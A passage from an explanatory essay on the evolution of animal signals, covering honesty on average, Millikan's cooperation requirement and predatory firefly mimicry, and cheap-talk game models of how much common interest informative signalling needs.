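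Owren and colleagues apply this to the alarm calls of vervet monkeys, which researchers had often compared to words. Many species' alarm calls are short, abrupt and noisy, and such sounds startle listeners through direct links from the ear to the brainstem. Infant vervets give eagle calls at falling leaves and leopard calls at warthogs, but when they hear an adult's alarm, they may freeze, run to their mothers or put themselves in more danger. They acquire adult responses only gradually over their first year. People who know a word can usually say it and understand it, so the comparison with language looks weak. Listeners may still get information from the calls. Owren and colleagues accept that the calls go with particular predators and that young monkeys learn to use this, but they reject the idea that the caller encodes a message.

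Owren and colleagues' influence definition is so broad that a monkey hitting another is signalling, as is a frog wrestling a rival for territory. They defend this by pointing out that biologists already accept many signals that work by touch, including unpleasant ones such as nips, and that nobody has given a principled way to separate these from blows. The table of signals, cues and coercion provides a way. A nip can be a signal if animals have evolved to retreat when nipped and nipping evolved because they do, whereas a blow that knocks a rival over works whether or not the rival has evolved to respond to it. The influence definition does exclude cues. When an infant monkey disappears into a bush and the leaves shake, its mother learns where it is, but infants didn't evolve to shake leaves to influence their mothers.

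They also raise a good objection to definitions that require benefit to both parties. Suppose a wandering bird listens to two territory owners singing at each other. If it judges one singer strong and moves on, both may have gained, and the song would then count as communication. If it judges the same singer weak and attacks, the same song would not count. It seems odd for the listener's decision to determine whether the singer was communicating. Counting benefits over many songs and listeners, rather than in each encounter, avoids most of this problem.

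The paper's most important claim is that receivers probably often end up somewhat worse off. An animal needs its senses to find food and detect predators as well as to deal with signals, so it can't remove every weakness that a sender might use. In some fish, the light-sensitive cells that help females spot prey also make males of certain colours stand out, regardless of the males' quality. If females evolve resistance to one trick, males that find another will do better. Owren and colleagues therefore expect senders eventually to find a weakness that receivers can't easily remove.

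### Why receivers keep responding

One argument against this view is that receivers evolve as well as senders. If a signal brings receivers no benefit on average, those that ignore it will do at least as well as those that respond, and better if responding harms them. Receivers should therefore evolve to ignore it. The sender then gains nothing by signalling, so selection should remove the signal too. Searcy and Nowicki point out that Dawkins and Krebs could easily explain why selfish animals would not signal honestly, but that the same reasoning, taken one step further, left no explanation of why they signal at all. Seyfarth, Cheney and colleagues (2010) argue against the influence view on similar grounds in *The central importance of information in studies of animal communication*.

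The argument doesn't require every signal to be true. Suppose a bird hears ten alarm calls. Seven are real, and three come from a rival that wants the food the bird will leave behind. The bird loses 1 unit each time it flees, but avoids a loss of 5 units when the predator is real. If it flees at every call, it gains 7 × 5 − 10 × 1 = 25 units compared with ignoring them all. Fleeing at every call remains the better choice as long as more than one call in five is real. Searcy and Nowicki call a signal "honest on average" when it is informative enough, often enough, for receivers to do better by using it than by ignoring it.

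"Average" here must refer to the mean, which accounts for the size of each gain and loss. Scarantino worries that "benefits on average" is the wrong phrase, because selection could favour a signal that does nothing in 80% of cases and saves the sender's life in the other 20%. But such a signal does benefit its sender on average, even though it doesn't help most of the time.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, as the same example shows. If nobody gave false alarms, the bird would flee only seven times and gain 7 × 5 − 7 × 1 = 28 units. False alarms therefore reduce its gain by 3 units, but it still does 25 units better than if it ignored every call. When Owren and colleagues say that receivers are often somewhat disadvantaged, they could mean that receivers do worse than they would with honest signallers, which the stability argument allows. Their claim contradicts the argument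 only if receivers keep responding to signals they would do better to ignore.

That can happen when receivers can't adapt. Selection can remove a response only if some animals respond less than others, pass this on to their offspring and lose little by it in other ways. A female fish that stopped noticing a male's colour might also stop noticing her prey. Receivers might also adapt slowly. Mann, in *Attribution of information in animal interaction*, suggests that if a species' outward behaviour can evolve faster than its perception, senders will often be ahead. He also cites work by Carl Bergstrom and Michael Lachmann on conditions in which the slower-evolving side does better. Slow adaptation would only delay the collapse, while a permanent constraint could prevent it.

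Scarantino reports a reply to such cases from Seyfarth and colleagues: even if a call acts directly on listeners' nervous systems, receivers must benefit, or selection would not have kept nervous systems that react this way. They are right that receivers must benefit, but the benefit need not come from the call. Selection can maintain a small fish's response to an anglerfish's lure because the same response gets it real worms, and real yellow leaves can likewise maintain the response that sundews exploit. Neither prey has any common interest with its predator.

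The stability argument is therefore strongest for signals in the strict sense. If animals respond to a call because of what responding to it did for their ancestors, the call must have been worth responding to. The argument is much weaker for coercion through the senses, where something else maintains the response. How often receivers are stuck with a response that harms them is an empirical question. The splitfins that stopped treating tail bands as food suggest that some receivers can escape even a trap that uses their feeding behaviour.

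### Information and common interest

Scarantino thinks each side has mistaken part of the explanation for the whole. Selection favours signals because of what they do for senders, so it is misleading to say that signals evolved to transfer information. But an account that leaves out information hides how signals differ from other ways of influencing a receiver. An alarm call may startle a vervet directly, but the monkey still has to choose how to escape, and what the call indicates about the predator explains that choice. Similarly, a courtship call may make a female ready to mate, but what it indicates about the male explains why she chooses him.

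This combination shows less about whether sender and receiver must cooperate than it may appear to, because Scarantino counts any change in probability as information. By that definition, a mammal's carbon dioxide carries information to a mosquito and an anglerfish's lure carries information to a small fish, though neither pair has any common interest.

Mann uses a more demanding idea of information, which does depend on common interest. His main example is the honeybee's waggle dance, in which a returning forager runs across the comb while shaking her body. The angle of the run corresponds to the direction of the food relative to the sun, and its duration to the distance. In 1954 the biologists J. B. S. Haldane and Helen Spurway worked out how much the dance tells other bees about direction. Before a dance, bees might fly off in any direction. Afterwards, their directions cluster around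 the food with a standard deviation of σ degrees. In bits per dance, the information is

log₂(360/σ) − log₂√(2πe)

where π and e are the usual mathematical constants. With the measured value of σ, 14.7 degrees, this comes to a little over 2.5 bits. That is roughly what it would take to pick one of six equal slices of the surrounding circle.

The philosopher Jessica Pfeifer objected that such a number may be unrelated to success. She imagined insects that can signal "east" or "west". One type always flies the wrong way, so the signal completely determines its direction and the measure gives 1 bit. Another type flies the right way 70% of the time, which gives only about 0.12 bits, but it finds more food. The same problem arose with the birds that responded to every alarm with the wrong escape. Mann replies that Haldane and Spurway measured how widely bees scattered around the actual food, so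 in their case more information means greater accuracy. The insects that always fly the wrong way would also not keep their signals for long, because the signals would not help them eat.

This reply works because dancer and follower have nearly the same goal. Both benefit when the colony finds food, so selection can improve the dance by making followers more accurate. Mann compares this to a telegraph, where one designer builds both ends for the same task. In such cases it makes sense to speak of a code, a set of correspondences between signals and the world that exists because it guides receivers well. When interests diverge, a more accurate receiver may leave the sender worse off, and a biologist has to consider the payoffs of each. Mann therefore concludes that it is more appropriate to speak of encoded information when sender and receiver have more interests in common. He sees a continuum,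 with cues and manipulations (roughly what the table calls coercion) at the edges of signalling and many mixed cases in between.

The philosopher Sahotra Sarkar doubts that the measure adds anything even for bees, since a biologist could instead compare how much food they find for a given effort. Mann grants that costs and benefits explain much, but thinks the mathematics of communication could still help to explain the form of a signal, such as why it contains repetition or how it withstands noise. He offers this more as a research programme than as a result. His conclusion is most convincing if it is about codes that both sides evolved to use, which do depend on cooperation. Information in the weaker sense doesn't, since bats learn where frogs are without having any interest in common with them.

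### Millikan's cooperation requirement

The philosopher Ruth Millikan turned this dependence into a condition on what can count as a signal at all. Her theory belongs to teleosemantics, a family of theories that explain what signals and thoughts mean by their functions. Artiga, in *Signaling without Cooperation*, sets out the mainstream version of the theory for a sender, a receiver and a signal R that represents some state of the world S:

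1. The sender has the function of producing R when S obtains.
2. The receiver has the function of bringing about some effect, and S is part of the Normal explanation of how it does so.
3. The two have evolved together in such a way that, for each of them, "the presence and proper functioning of the other" is a Normal condition of performing properly.

Millikan capitalises "Normal" to distinguish her term from "usual". A Normal explanation describes how a trait performed its function on the past occasions that led selection to keep it, and a Normal condition is one that such an explanation must include. A heart's Normal conditions include a supply of blood and connections to the right vessels.

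For the Siberian jays, the receivers' function is to escape. Jays dive when they hear a call because doing so helped them escape in the past when there was a hawk, so the call means something like "hawk". It would still mean this if most calls were false alarms, because false alarms did not help preserve the response. The jays also meet the third condition, the cooperation requirement, because calling and diving each help to explain why the other lasted.

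To cooperate in this sense, sender and receiver must each gain something from what the other does, and that gain must be part of why selection kept their own behaviour. They don't have to want exactly the same thing. Artiga points out that Maynard Smith and Harper used "common interest" to mean something stronger, which is that both animals rank the possible outcomes in the same order. A hungry chick begging for food might prefer a large meal to a moderate one, while its parent, which has other chicks to feed, might prefer to give it the moderate one. Both would still prefer either meal to none. This partial common interest can be enough for begging to satisfy Millikan's condition, even if the chick exaggerates its hunger and uses energy begging.

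Even a predator and its prey can have partial common interest. Gazelles sometimes make a series of stiff, high jumps when a predator is near. According to two of the explanations Artiga mentions, the jumps show that the gazelle has seen the predator or that it is healthy and hard to catch. If the predator gives up, both animals avoid a chase that would probably have failed. Rivals that threaten each other may also both prefer to settle the dispute without a fight. Many of the conflicts that interested Dawkins and Krebs therefore pose no problem for the cooperation requirement. How much the two sides' interests must overlap before signals can carry information is a separate question, which requires modelling their payoffs.

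### Fireflies that answer with another species' flash

A harder objection comes from predators that imitate their prey's mating signals. When a male *Photinus macdermotti* firefly flashes, a female of his species that is willing to mate flashes back, and he flies to her. A hungry female of another firefly species, *Photuris versicolor*, can give the same reply and eat the male when he arrives. An Australian katydid likewise imitates the sounds that female cicadas make in courtship, and bolas spiders release a scent like that of female moths.

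The philosopher Kim Sterelny raised such cases against the cooperation requirement in 1995, and Ulrich Stegmann developed the firefly example in 2009. Artiga presents the problem as three claims that can't all be true:

- Millikan's conditions, as stated above, are correct.
- The predator's flash is a signal, and it means that a *Photinus* female is willing to mate.
- The conditions are incompatible with the predator's flash having that meaning.

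The second claim is attractive because it seems to explain the male's behaviour. He approaches the predator for the same reason he approaches a female of his own species, so it is natural to say that he received the same message from both and that it was false from the predator.

Two things support the third claim. The predator and the male appear to have no common interest in this exchange, since she gains a meal and he dies. Her flash also lacks the required function. Selection kept her ability to give it because it attracted prey, not because it signalled the presence of a willing *Photinus* female, who is absent from the exchange.

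#### Giving up the requirement

Sterelny responded by treating Millikan's conditions as one way to be a signal among others. On this view, they describe the jays and the bees correctly, but the predator needs a different account. Anyone who already doubts that all signals have a single nature can easily accept this, but it leaves open what the different kinds of signal have in common.

Stegmann and, separately, the philosopher Rosa Cao look only at the receiver. As Artiga describes Stegmann's theory, an item represents something if a receiver uses it and the receiver's mechanism could perform its function only because items of that type corresponded to something else in the world. A male firefly's response succeeded in the past because flashes of this type corresponded to willing females, so on this theory the flash means "willing female" even when a predator produces it.

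The drawback is that much else also counts as a representation. Smoke would represent fire to any animal that had evolved to flee from it. The rustling mouse would represent food to an owl, and we would need another way to distinguish cues from signals. Meaning also varies with the audience. A male wolf spider courts by waving and tapping his front legs, which attracts females but also helps jumping spiders find him. On Stegmann's theory, the display means "food" if only a jumping spider sees it, and nothing if nobody does. Artiga considers another version in which a display means whatever any potential receiver would take it to mean, so every performance has several meanings at once. On Millikan's theory, even a display that no female sees means that a male is willing to mate, because displays of its kind evolved to indicate that.

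Whether this drawback is acceptable depends on what the theory is for. Saying that the display stands for food makes sense if the aim is to explain what happens in the jumping spider, but it is less helpful for explaining why male wolf spiders wave their legs. Classifying communication requires explaining both sides, so a theory that leaves out the sender can't do it alone.

#### Denying that the predator signals

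Artiga's simplest reply is to keep Millikan's conditions and reject the second claim. On this view, the predator's flash is not a signal and means nothing. The male mistakes it for one because it looks like one, and this mistake is enough to explain why he approaches.

To make this seem less ad hoc, Artiga compares the fireflies with blister beetles. Newly hatched beetle larvae gather at the tip of a plant stem in a clump that looks and smells like a female bee. When a male bee tries to mate with the clump, the larvae cling to him and eventually reach a bees' nest, where they live as parasites. Nobody thinks the clump has to be a female bee to fool him. Artiga also notes that biologists study this kind of mimicry alongside camouflage, fish that resemble dead leaves, and lizards whose bright tails draw attacks away from the rest of the body. All of these cause other animals to misidentify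 something, whether or not they involve signals.

This reply is consistent, but it means that one of two identical flashes can have a meaning while the other has none. If the predator's flash means nothing, it can't be false either, so biologists who say she sends a false mating signal have to describe her behaviour differently. The comparison with the beetles also assumes what it needs to show. A clump of larvae isn't a bee because being a bee depends on ancestry, but whether being a particular signal depends on who produces it is less clear. The flash could be like a forged banknote, which isn't a banknote, or like a lie in English, which is still an English sentence.

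#### Inheriting the meaning by copying

Artiga's other replies reject the third claim. One is that the predator's flash is a copy of the *Photinus* female's flash and takes over its meaning. Selection tends to keep the two flashes alike, because if *Photinus* females evolved a brighter reply, it would favour predators that did the same. Artiga draws on the philosopher Richard Boyd, who explains many natural kinds as clusters of properties that some underlying process keeps together. On this view, both flashes belong to one kind of signal. *Photinus* males and females give the signal its meaning because they meet the cooperation requirement, and the predator uses it falsely.

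Stegmann had already considered and rejected this answer. In Millikan's technical sense, one thing reproduces another only if the original is directly responsible for the copy's properties, as when a parrot learns to say "hello". No individual female's flash causes the predator's flash in this way. The two species' flash organs are not copies of each other either, which would also have met Millikan's definition.

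Artiga replies that biologists recognise looser kinds of copying, such as that between two small fish, fathead minnows and brook sticklebacks. Minnows that know the smell of pike react to it with fright, and sticklebacks in their company learn to do the same. The sticklebacks can then pass the reaction on to other minnows. It seems reasonable to call this one behaviour, although it crosses species. But the example is closer to the parrot than to the predator, because sticklebacks learn the reaction from minnows. Selection matched the predator's flash to the female's over many generations, without any predator having to learn it from a female.

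Too much could also count as copying. Selection makes stick insects resemble sticks, and they would presumably keep resembling them if sticks slowly changed colour, but that doesn't make the insects a kind of stick. Artiga requires the shared kind to be important for science. This excludes absurd cases, but deciding which kinds are important still takes a good deal of judgement.

In a bolder version of the reply, Artiga treats the flash-producing mechanisms of the two species as one biological kind, and applies the cooperation requirement to that kind as a whole and the males who respond to it. Since most of the benefit comes from *Photinus* females, the kind has partial common interest with the males, and the predators only make it less reliable. Artiga admits that this is his most revisionary proposal. It implies that a predator's flash mechanism fails in one of its functions whenever it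 helps her catch a male, because it has flashed when no willing *Photinus* female was there. He answers that this is only another way of saying that the flash is false, and that the same mechanism can succeed in a different function, catching prey. Even so, grouping the mechanisms of two species by what they imitate would disrupt much of biology to solve a problem about meaning.

Artiga doesn't choose between these replies, but the more modest copying reply fits best with how this classification treats senders and receivers, because it distinguishes the firefly from the anglerfish. Both predators depend on a response that evolved for something else, and both would fail if the thing they imitate disappeared. But worms don't look like worms because fish bite them, whereas *Photinus* females flash because males come to them. It is therefore reasonable to call the anglerfish's lure coercion,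 since it exploits a cue, and the predatory firefly's flash a false signal, since it exploits a working signal. The lyrebird's imitation of an alarm call, which could have gone in either category, is a false signal for the same reason. The clump of beetle larvae also gives off a false signal, even though it isn't a bee, if female bees evolved their scent to attract males.

The cooperation requirement then applies to the exchange that established the signal, not to every pair of animals that uses it. A *Photuris* female and a *Photinus* male may have no common interest, and she can still send him a signal. This choice also has a drawback, because it requires a rule for when an imitation is close enough to count as the same signal. The most natural rule is that it counts when receivers' evolved response to the imitation is the same as their response to the original. Receivers then determine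 what counts as the same signal, which is part of what Stegmann and Cao wanted, although whether there was a signal to imitate still depends on the sender's history.

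## How much common interest signalling needs

A signal can become established when sender and receiver share only some interests, but no signal can survive if their interests differ too much. Economists and philosophers have used sender-receiver games to look for this limit. Most of these games are cheap talk, meaning that sending a signal doesn't itself reduce the sender's payoff, so no such penalty can keep the sender honest. Whether signals carry information therefore depends on the sender's and receiver's preferences about what the receiver does.

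### A sender that always wants more

A hungry chick might want more food than its parent wants to give. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses disagreements of this kind. In a simple version of its model, the chick's hunger, *θ*, is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and only the chick knows it. The parent wants to give an amount of food equal to *θ*, while the chick wants *θ* + *b*, where *b* is its bias. Each side loses the square of the difference between the amount it wanted and the amount the parent gives.

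The chick can't have a separate call for every level of hunger. If its bias is 0.1 and the parent believes every call, a chick with a hunger of 0.3 gets exactly what it wants by giving the call for 0.4. Other chicks would exaggerate too, so the parent could no longer believe the calls.

Two vaguer calls can work, however. Suppose the chick peeps when its hunger is below 0.3 and squawks when it is above. The parent's best response is to give the middle of each range, which is 0.15 for a peep and 0.65 for a squawk. A chick with a hunger of 0.3 wants 0.4, which is equally far from both amounts, so hungrier chicks do better by squawking and less hungry ones by peeping. Neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, so this is an equilibrium.

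In every equilibrium of the model, the sender divides the range of possible states into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the actual state. Kono and Kandori (2021) found and corrected mistakes in the original proof that these equilibria exist, but the theorem was right.

Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, works out where the boundaries between intervals must fall. If *θ*ₙ₋₁, *θ*ₙ and *θ*ₙ₊₁ are neighbouring boundaries, then

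*θ*ₙ₊₁ − *θ*ₙ = (*θ*ₙ − *θ*ₙ₋₁) + 4*b*

so each interval is 4*b* longer than the one below it. With a bias of 0.1, the two intervals are 0.3 and 0.7 long. Two calls can work only if *b* is less than 1/4, because otherwise the upper interval would take up the whole range. Three calls require a bias below 1/12, and four require one below 1/24. So as interests diverge, fewer distinct calls survive, and once the bias reaches 1/4, only pooling is left.

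Pooling is also possible when the bias is small, but parents and chicks both do better on average when calls are informative. With a bias of 0.1, the two calls reduce the parent's average loss from 0.083 to 0.031. The chick's average loss is always *b*² more than the parent's, so it falls by the same amount. A chick might still gain from a single exaggeration that its parent believed.

These limits are stricter than many animals would face, because hunger in the model can take any value, which lets the chick exaggerate slightly. Wolitzky shows that complete honesty is possible with a small enough bias if there are only a few states. Suppose hunger can only be 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4. With a bias of 0.1, a chick that isn't hungry wants 0.1 units of food. It gets no food if it signals honestly, but that is closer to what it wants than the 0.25 units it would get by pretending to be at the next level.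 A bird that has to distinguish only hawks from martens is in a similar position, since it can't exaggerate a marten slightly.

A sender can also be informative about one thing while having an obvious motive to mislead about another. Wolitzky gives an example from the economists Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh, in which a seller has two goods and wants a customer to buy either of them. Praising both goods is pointless, because the seller would do so whatever they were like. But the seller can credibly say which is better, and in the example this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. This depends on the seller not caring which good the customer buys. If one were slightly more profitable, the seller would be tempted to recommend it every time, and Wolitzky considers it unclear how well such equilibria would survive small changes like this.

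### Counting disagreements

The chick and its parent both want hungrier chicks to get more food, and their preferred amounts always differ by the same margin, so a single number describes their conflict. Most conflicts are less regular. *Communication and Common Interest* (Godfrey-Smith and Martínez, 2013) introduced a measure for comparing them, called *C*, based on how the sender and receiver rank the receiver's possible acts.

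To calculate *C*, take one state of the world and go through every pair of acts. A pair counts as a disagreement if the sender prefers one act and the receiver prefers the other. Then find the average number of disagreements per state, *τ*, giving more weight to more probable states. With *n* possible acts there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so

*C* = 1 − 2*τ* / [*n*(*n* − 1)]

*C* is the average share of pairs of acts that the sender and receiver rank in the same order. It is 1 if their rankings are identical in every state and 0 if they are exactly reversed in every state.

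Martínez and Godfrey-Smith give an example in a later paper, *Common Interest and Signaling Games* (2015). The three states are equally likely, and each cell gives the sender's payoff and then the receiver's.

| Receiver's act | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | 5, 0 | 2, 4 | 0, 5 |
| Act 2 | 6, 5 | 0, 0 | 1, 6 |
| Act 3 | 0, 6 | 6, 6 | 5, 3 |
| **Disagreements** | 2 | 0 | 2 |

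In states 1 and 3, the sender and receiver both prefer act 2 to act 1. Act 3 is the sender's least favourite and the receiver's favourite in state 1, and the reverse in state 3, so each of these states has two disagreements. In state 2, they rank the acts identically. The average is 4/3 disagreements per state, so *C* is 1 − (2/6)(4/3) = 5/9.

An advantage of *C* is that a researcher needs to know only which acts each side prefers, not by how much. But this means a payoff difference of 1 unit counts as much as a difference of 99. *C* also gives agreement about the best act no more weight than agreement about the worst two. Martínez and Godfrey-Smith tried giving the best acts extra weight, but the weighted measure predicted communication less well.

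### Searching random games

Godfrey-Smith and Martínez used *C* to look beyond the few games that theorists usually study. With three equally likely states and three acts, *C* has ten possible values. For each value, they generated 1,500 games with random payoffs between 0 and 99. They then searched each game by computer for an information-using equilibrium, a stable pair of strategies in which the receiver's acts vary with the state because of the signals. They tested for this by measuring the mutual information between states and acts, since measuring it between states and signals would have included signals that receivers ignore.

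The share of games with an information-using equilibrium rose steadily with *C*. Only a small minority had one at the lowest levels of *C*. The search could miss equilibria, so the true shares may be higher. Even at *C* = 1 the share was below 100%, because in some games one act is best in every state and the receiver has no use for information. That should happen by chance in about one in nine of these games.

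A high *C* therefore makes informative signalling more likely but doesn't guarantee it. For example, the alarm-calling bird that always wants others to dive agrees with them about hawks but not about martens, so *C* is 1/2. But it would give the same call for both predators, so the others would learn nothing from it. Kamada and Siththaranjan (2025) prove a general version of this in *When Can Communication Be Informative?* If the receiver has only two acts, cheap talk can be informative only if both sides prefer the first act in one state and the second act in another.

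How much each side's ranking changes between states also matters. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez found that receivers whose ranking hardly changed rarely used information, since one act served them well in almost every state. Senders whose ranking hardly changed could still be informative, and for them the share of games with information-using equilibria peaked at intermediate values of *C*. If such a sender agreed with the receiver about everything, the receiver's ranking would hardly change either, so the receiver would have little reason to use the signal. With some disagreement, the receiver needs to know the state, and the two can sometimes reach a compromise.

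Godfrey-Smith and Martínez acknowledge that they didn't consider which games are biologically plausible. Animals' interactions are not a random sample of possible payoffs, so the shares are weak evidence of how common signalling is in nature.

### Information between opponents

A few of the random games had information-using equilibria even though *C* was 0. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez built a simpler game to show how this can happen:

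| Receiver's act | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | 5, 5 | 2, 4 | 2, 1 |
| Act 2 | 6, 0 | 0, 6 | 3, 0 |
| Act 3 | 0, 6 | 6, 0 | 0, 3 |

Suppose the sender whistles in state 1, rattles in state 3, and whistles or rattles with equal probability in state 2. The receiver responds to a whistle with act 1. It responds to a rattle with act 2 with probability 2/3 and act 3 with probability 1/3.

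After a whistle, state 1 is twice as likely as state 2. Act 3 is the receiver's best act in state 1 but earns it nothing in state 2, so after a whistle it earns the receiver 4 on average, while act 1 earns about 4.7. Sometimes whistling in state 2 therefore protects the sender from being exploited in state 1.

After a rattle, state 3 is twice as likely as state 2, and every act gives the receiver an average of 2. The receiver therefore does no worse by mixing acts 2 and 3, and this mixture stops the sender from changing its calls. In state 1, the sender does best if the receiver chooses act 2, which gives the sender 6. But the receiver answers a rattle with act 3 a third of the time, so rattling would give the sender an average of 4, while whistling always gives it 5. In states 2 and 3, both calls give the sender an average of 2, so it has no reason to change its call there either.

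The mutual information between states and acts is 0.67 bits, compared with 1.58 for perfect signalling with three equally likely states. But this equilibrium is very fragile. Since all three acts are equally good after a rattle, the receiver could switch to act 1 without losing anything. It would then always do act 1, so its acts would carry no information about the state. The signalling also benefits neither side. The sender averages 3 and the receiver about 3.3, the same as if the receiver always did act 1. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez found that information is harder to lose in some other games with *C* = 0.

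Two sides can rank acts in opposite orders and still have an act that is good for both. In state 1 of this game, act 1 gives each side 5 out of a possible 6, but *C* doesn't depend on how close the second-best act is to the best. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez therefore tried a stricter measure, which also counts whether the two sides agree that an act is better or worse than the average for that state. They found games with information-using equilibria even when this measure was 0.

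Kamada and Siththaranjan go further, describing a game in which the two sides have opposite rankings in every state and both still gain from signalling. The game has three states. State 2 occurs half the time, and the other two occur a quarter of the time each.

| Receiver's act | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | 0, 4 | 4, 0 | 0, 4 |
| Act 2 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 3 |
| Act 3 | 4, 0 | 0, 4 | 4, 0 |

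The sender again whistles in state 1, rattles in state 3 and does each half the time in state 2. The receiver responds to a rattle with act 2 and to a whistle with act 1 or act 3, chosen at random. Each side then averages 2.25, compared with 2 if there were no signals. (The paper prints 2.75, but the payoffs in its own table give 2.25.)

The sender and receiver never agree about which act is better, but they do agree about when to compromise. Act 2 gives each of them a payoff of 3 in state 3 but only 1 in state 1, so both gain if the receiver uses it more in state 3. *C* doesn't measure this agreement, because it compares acts within a state, not across states. Suen (2022) reaches a similar conclusion from a model with two states, in which the sender chooses what to investigate and then reports the result by cheap talk. Whether the reports can be informative depends more on how payoffs change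 between states than on whether the two sides rank the acts alike.

Kamada and Siththaranjan also prove that when there are only two states, the receiver cannot gain if its rankings are the reverse of the sender's. If one call makes state 1 more likely, another must make state 2 more likely. Suppose the receiver responded differently to the two calls because this served it better. In state 1, the response to the first call would then be better for the receiver and worse for the sender than the response to the second, so the sender would give the second call.

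Conflict is stricter in a constant-sum game, where the two payoffs in each state add up to the same total whatever the receiver does, so one side can gain only what the other loses. Neither of the last two games is constant-sum. In state 3 of Kamada and Siththaranjan's game, for example, act 2 produces a total of 6 and the other acts produce 4.

Neither the sender nor the receiver can benefit from cheap talk in a constant-sum game. The receiver can ignore the signals, so it does at least as well as it would with no information. The sender can signal at random, which keeps the receiver from doing any better than that. Because any gain to the receiver is a loss to the sender, the sender would not accept a lower payoff than random signalling gives it. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez do not claim that information-using equilibria exist in such games.

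### Taking turns to exploit each other

An equilibrium may exist without a population ever reaching it. In their 2015 paper, Martínez and Godfrey-Smith simulated how senders and receivers would evolve. They used the replicator dynamics, a standard model of selection in which

rate of change of *xᵢ* = *xᵢ*(*πᵢ* − *π*)

where *xᵢ* is the share of a population that uses strategy *i*, *πᵢ* is that strategy's average payoff and *π* is the average payoff in the population. Strategies that do better than average therefore spread. With three states, three messages and three acts, there are 27 possible strategies for senders and 27 for receivers.

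They again generated 1,500 random games at each of the ten levels of *C*, and started each game from 1,000 random mixtures of strategies. The share of runs that ended with communication rose steadily with *C*. Across the ten levels, this share correlated at 0.999 with the share of games that had an information-using equilibrium in the 2013 study. Two steadily rising series will usually be strongly correlated, but so close a match suggests that no particular level of *C* makes it especially hard for selection to reach communication. Communication never evolved in 165 of the games with *C* = 1, and in all of these a single act was best in every state.

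At *C* = 0, a small share of runs ended with communication, but none of these settled into an information-using equilibrium, and most cycled. The hawk-and-marten birds can illustrate the simplest kind of cycle if the sender now gains whenever the receiver chooses the wrong escape. Suppose receivers have learned to dive at whistles and fly up at rattles. Senders do best by whistling for martens and rattling for hawks. Receivers then do best by swapping their responses, after which senders swap their calls again. The two sides take turns to benefit, but the receiver's act depends perfectly on the predator at every stage, so the mutual information stays at 1 bit.

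The simulated cycles were less complete. In one game, senders always whistled in state 3, sometimes whistled in state 2 and never whistled in state 1. Receivers responded to a whistle with either act 1 or act 2. The payoffs for those responses were:

| Response to a whistle | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | 0, 95 | 57, 26 |
| Act 2 | 99, 1 | 15, 62 |

When senders rarely whistle in state 2, a whistle usually indicates state 3, and receivers that respond with act 2 do better. As act 2 becomes more common, senders gain a lot by whistling in state 2, so that behaviour spreads. Receivers then do better with act 1, which gives them a payoff of 95 in state 2. But once most receivers have switched to act 1, senders get nothing for whistling in state 2, so they do it less and the cycle begins again. The mutual information stayed between 0.67 and 0.69 bits throughout.

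Martínez and Godfrey-Smith see some cooperation in this cycle as well as exploitation. Since senders never whistle in state 1, receivers can rely on a whistle to rule that state out. If we treat the mixture of states behind each call as a single state, the rankings are no longer reversed, and at one point in the cycle *C* calculated this way is about two-thirds. But this agreement depends entirely on how senders currently use their calls, which they can change at any time. Martínez's *Deception as cooperation* similarly treats sender and receiver as jointly managing a channel, even though each has its own standard for how well it works.

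Real animals probably could not sustain such cycles. When Martínez and Godfrey-Smith gave each strategy a 0.5% chance of mutating into one of the others, no run with *C* = 0 ended with communication. They leave open whether communication could survive if some mutations were more likely than others. In another game, senders identified the state perfectly about half the time, in an apparently chaotic pattern, but this too was unrealistic because it required some strategies to become extremely rare and then recover. When the researchers treated any strategy used by fewer than one in ten billion as extinct, perfect signalling no longer appeared.

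### Gains for both sides

An older model seems to contradict the finding that information can survive with *C* = 0. In *Cooperation, Conflict and the Evolution of Communication*, Noble (1999) modelled calls about something present half the time, such as food. If the receiver responds when there is food, the sender gets a payoff *P*ₛ and the receiver gets *P*ᵣ, either of which can be negative. Honest calling is stable only if *P*ₛ is larger than the cost of calling and *P*ᵣ larger than the cost of responding.

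Noble then simulated populations of 100 animals for 500 generations, setting both costs to 1 and trying every whole-number value of the two payoffs from −5 to 5. Stable communication appeared only where both sides gained. When signals could vary in strength, communication also appeared briefly at the edge of this region, for example when *P*ₛ was 5 and *P*ᵣ was 0.

A larger benefit to receivers (*P*ᵣ) sometimes prevented communication. In populations that began without signals, calls could evolve when *P*ᵣ was 2 but not when it was higher. At higher values, responding benefited receivers so much that they did it all the time, in case there was food, so senders had no reason to call.

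The two results are compatible because Noble defines conflict differently. For him, interests conflict when a response to the signal benefits one side and harms the other. This is much closer to what Millikan's cooperation requirement rules out, since she asks whether each side gained from the other's part in the exchange. *C* instead compares the two sides' rankings, so it can be low when both sides gain and higher when they don't. Kamada and Siththaranjan's sender and receiver have opposite rankings in every state, yet both gain from signalling, so they could meet Millikan's condition. The bird that wants others to dive whichever predator is present agrees with them about half the time, but no signal that takes little effort to send can last between them.

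Information-using equilibria at *C* = 0 therefore don't refute the requirement, but they do show that information can pass without any benefit. In the game with 0.67 bits, neither side gains anything from signalling, so a gain couldn't explain why selection kept it, and it could easily disappear for the same reason. Kamada and Siththaranjan even describe a case in which the sender would be much better off if the receiver had no information. In one state, both of the acts that the sender's messages can bring about are disastrous for the sender, and no message would lead the receiver to choose the safe act.

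The cycles of exploitation are a more serious challenge to the common-interest requirement. Each side's behaviour spreads because of how the other behaves, as the definition of a signal requires, but at the other's expense. If such cycles were common and lasting, there would be signals without cooperation. They were rare in the simulations and disappeared when mutation was included, so the requirement seems sound for signals that last, provided that "common interest" means that both sides gain, not that they agree on which acts are best.

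Even a real common interest may not be enough to make cheap talk informative. A healthy gazelle that is hard to catch and its predator both want to avoid a pointless chase. But an unhealthy gazelle also wants the predator to give up, and the predator can only chase or not chase. By Kamada and Siththaranjan's result for two acts, the predator could learn nothing about the gazelle's health from cheap talk. If the gazelle's high jumps do reveal its health, something must prevent weaker gazelles from jumping in the same way.

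## What keeps signals honest when interests conflict

A signal is honest to the extent that receivers can learn from it what they need to know. It only has to be honest on average, in Searcy and Nowicki's sense.

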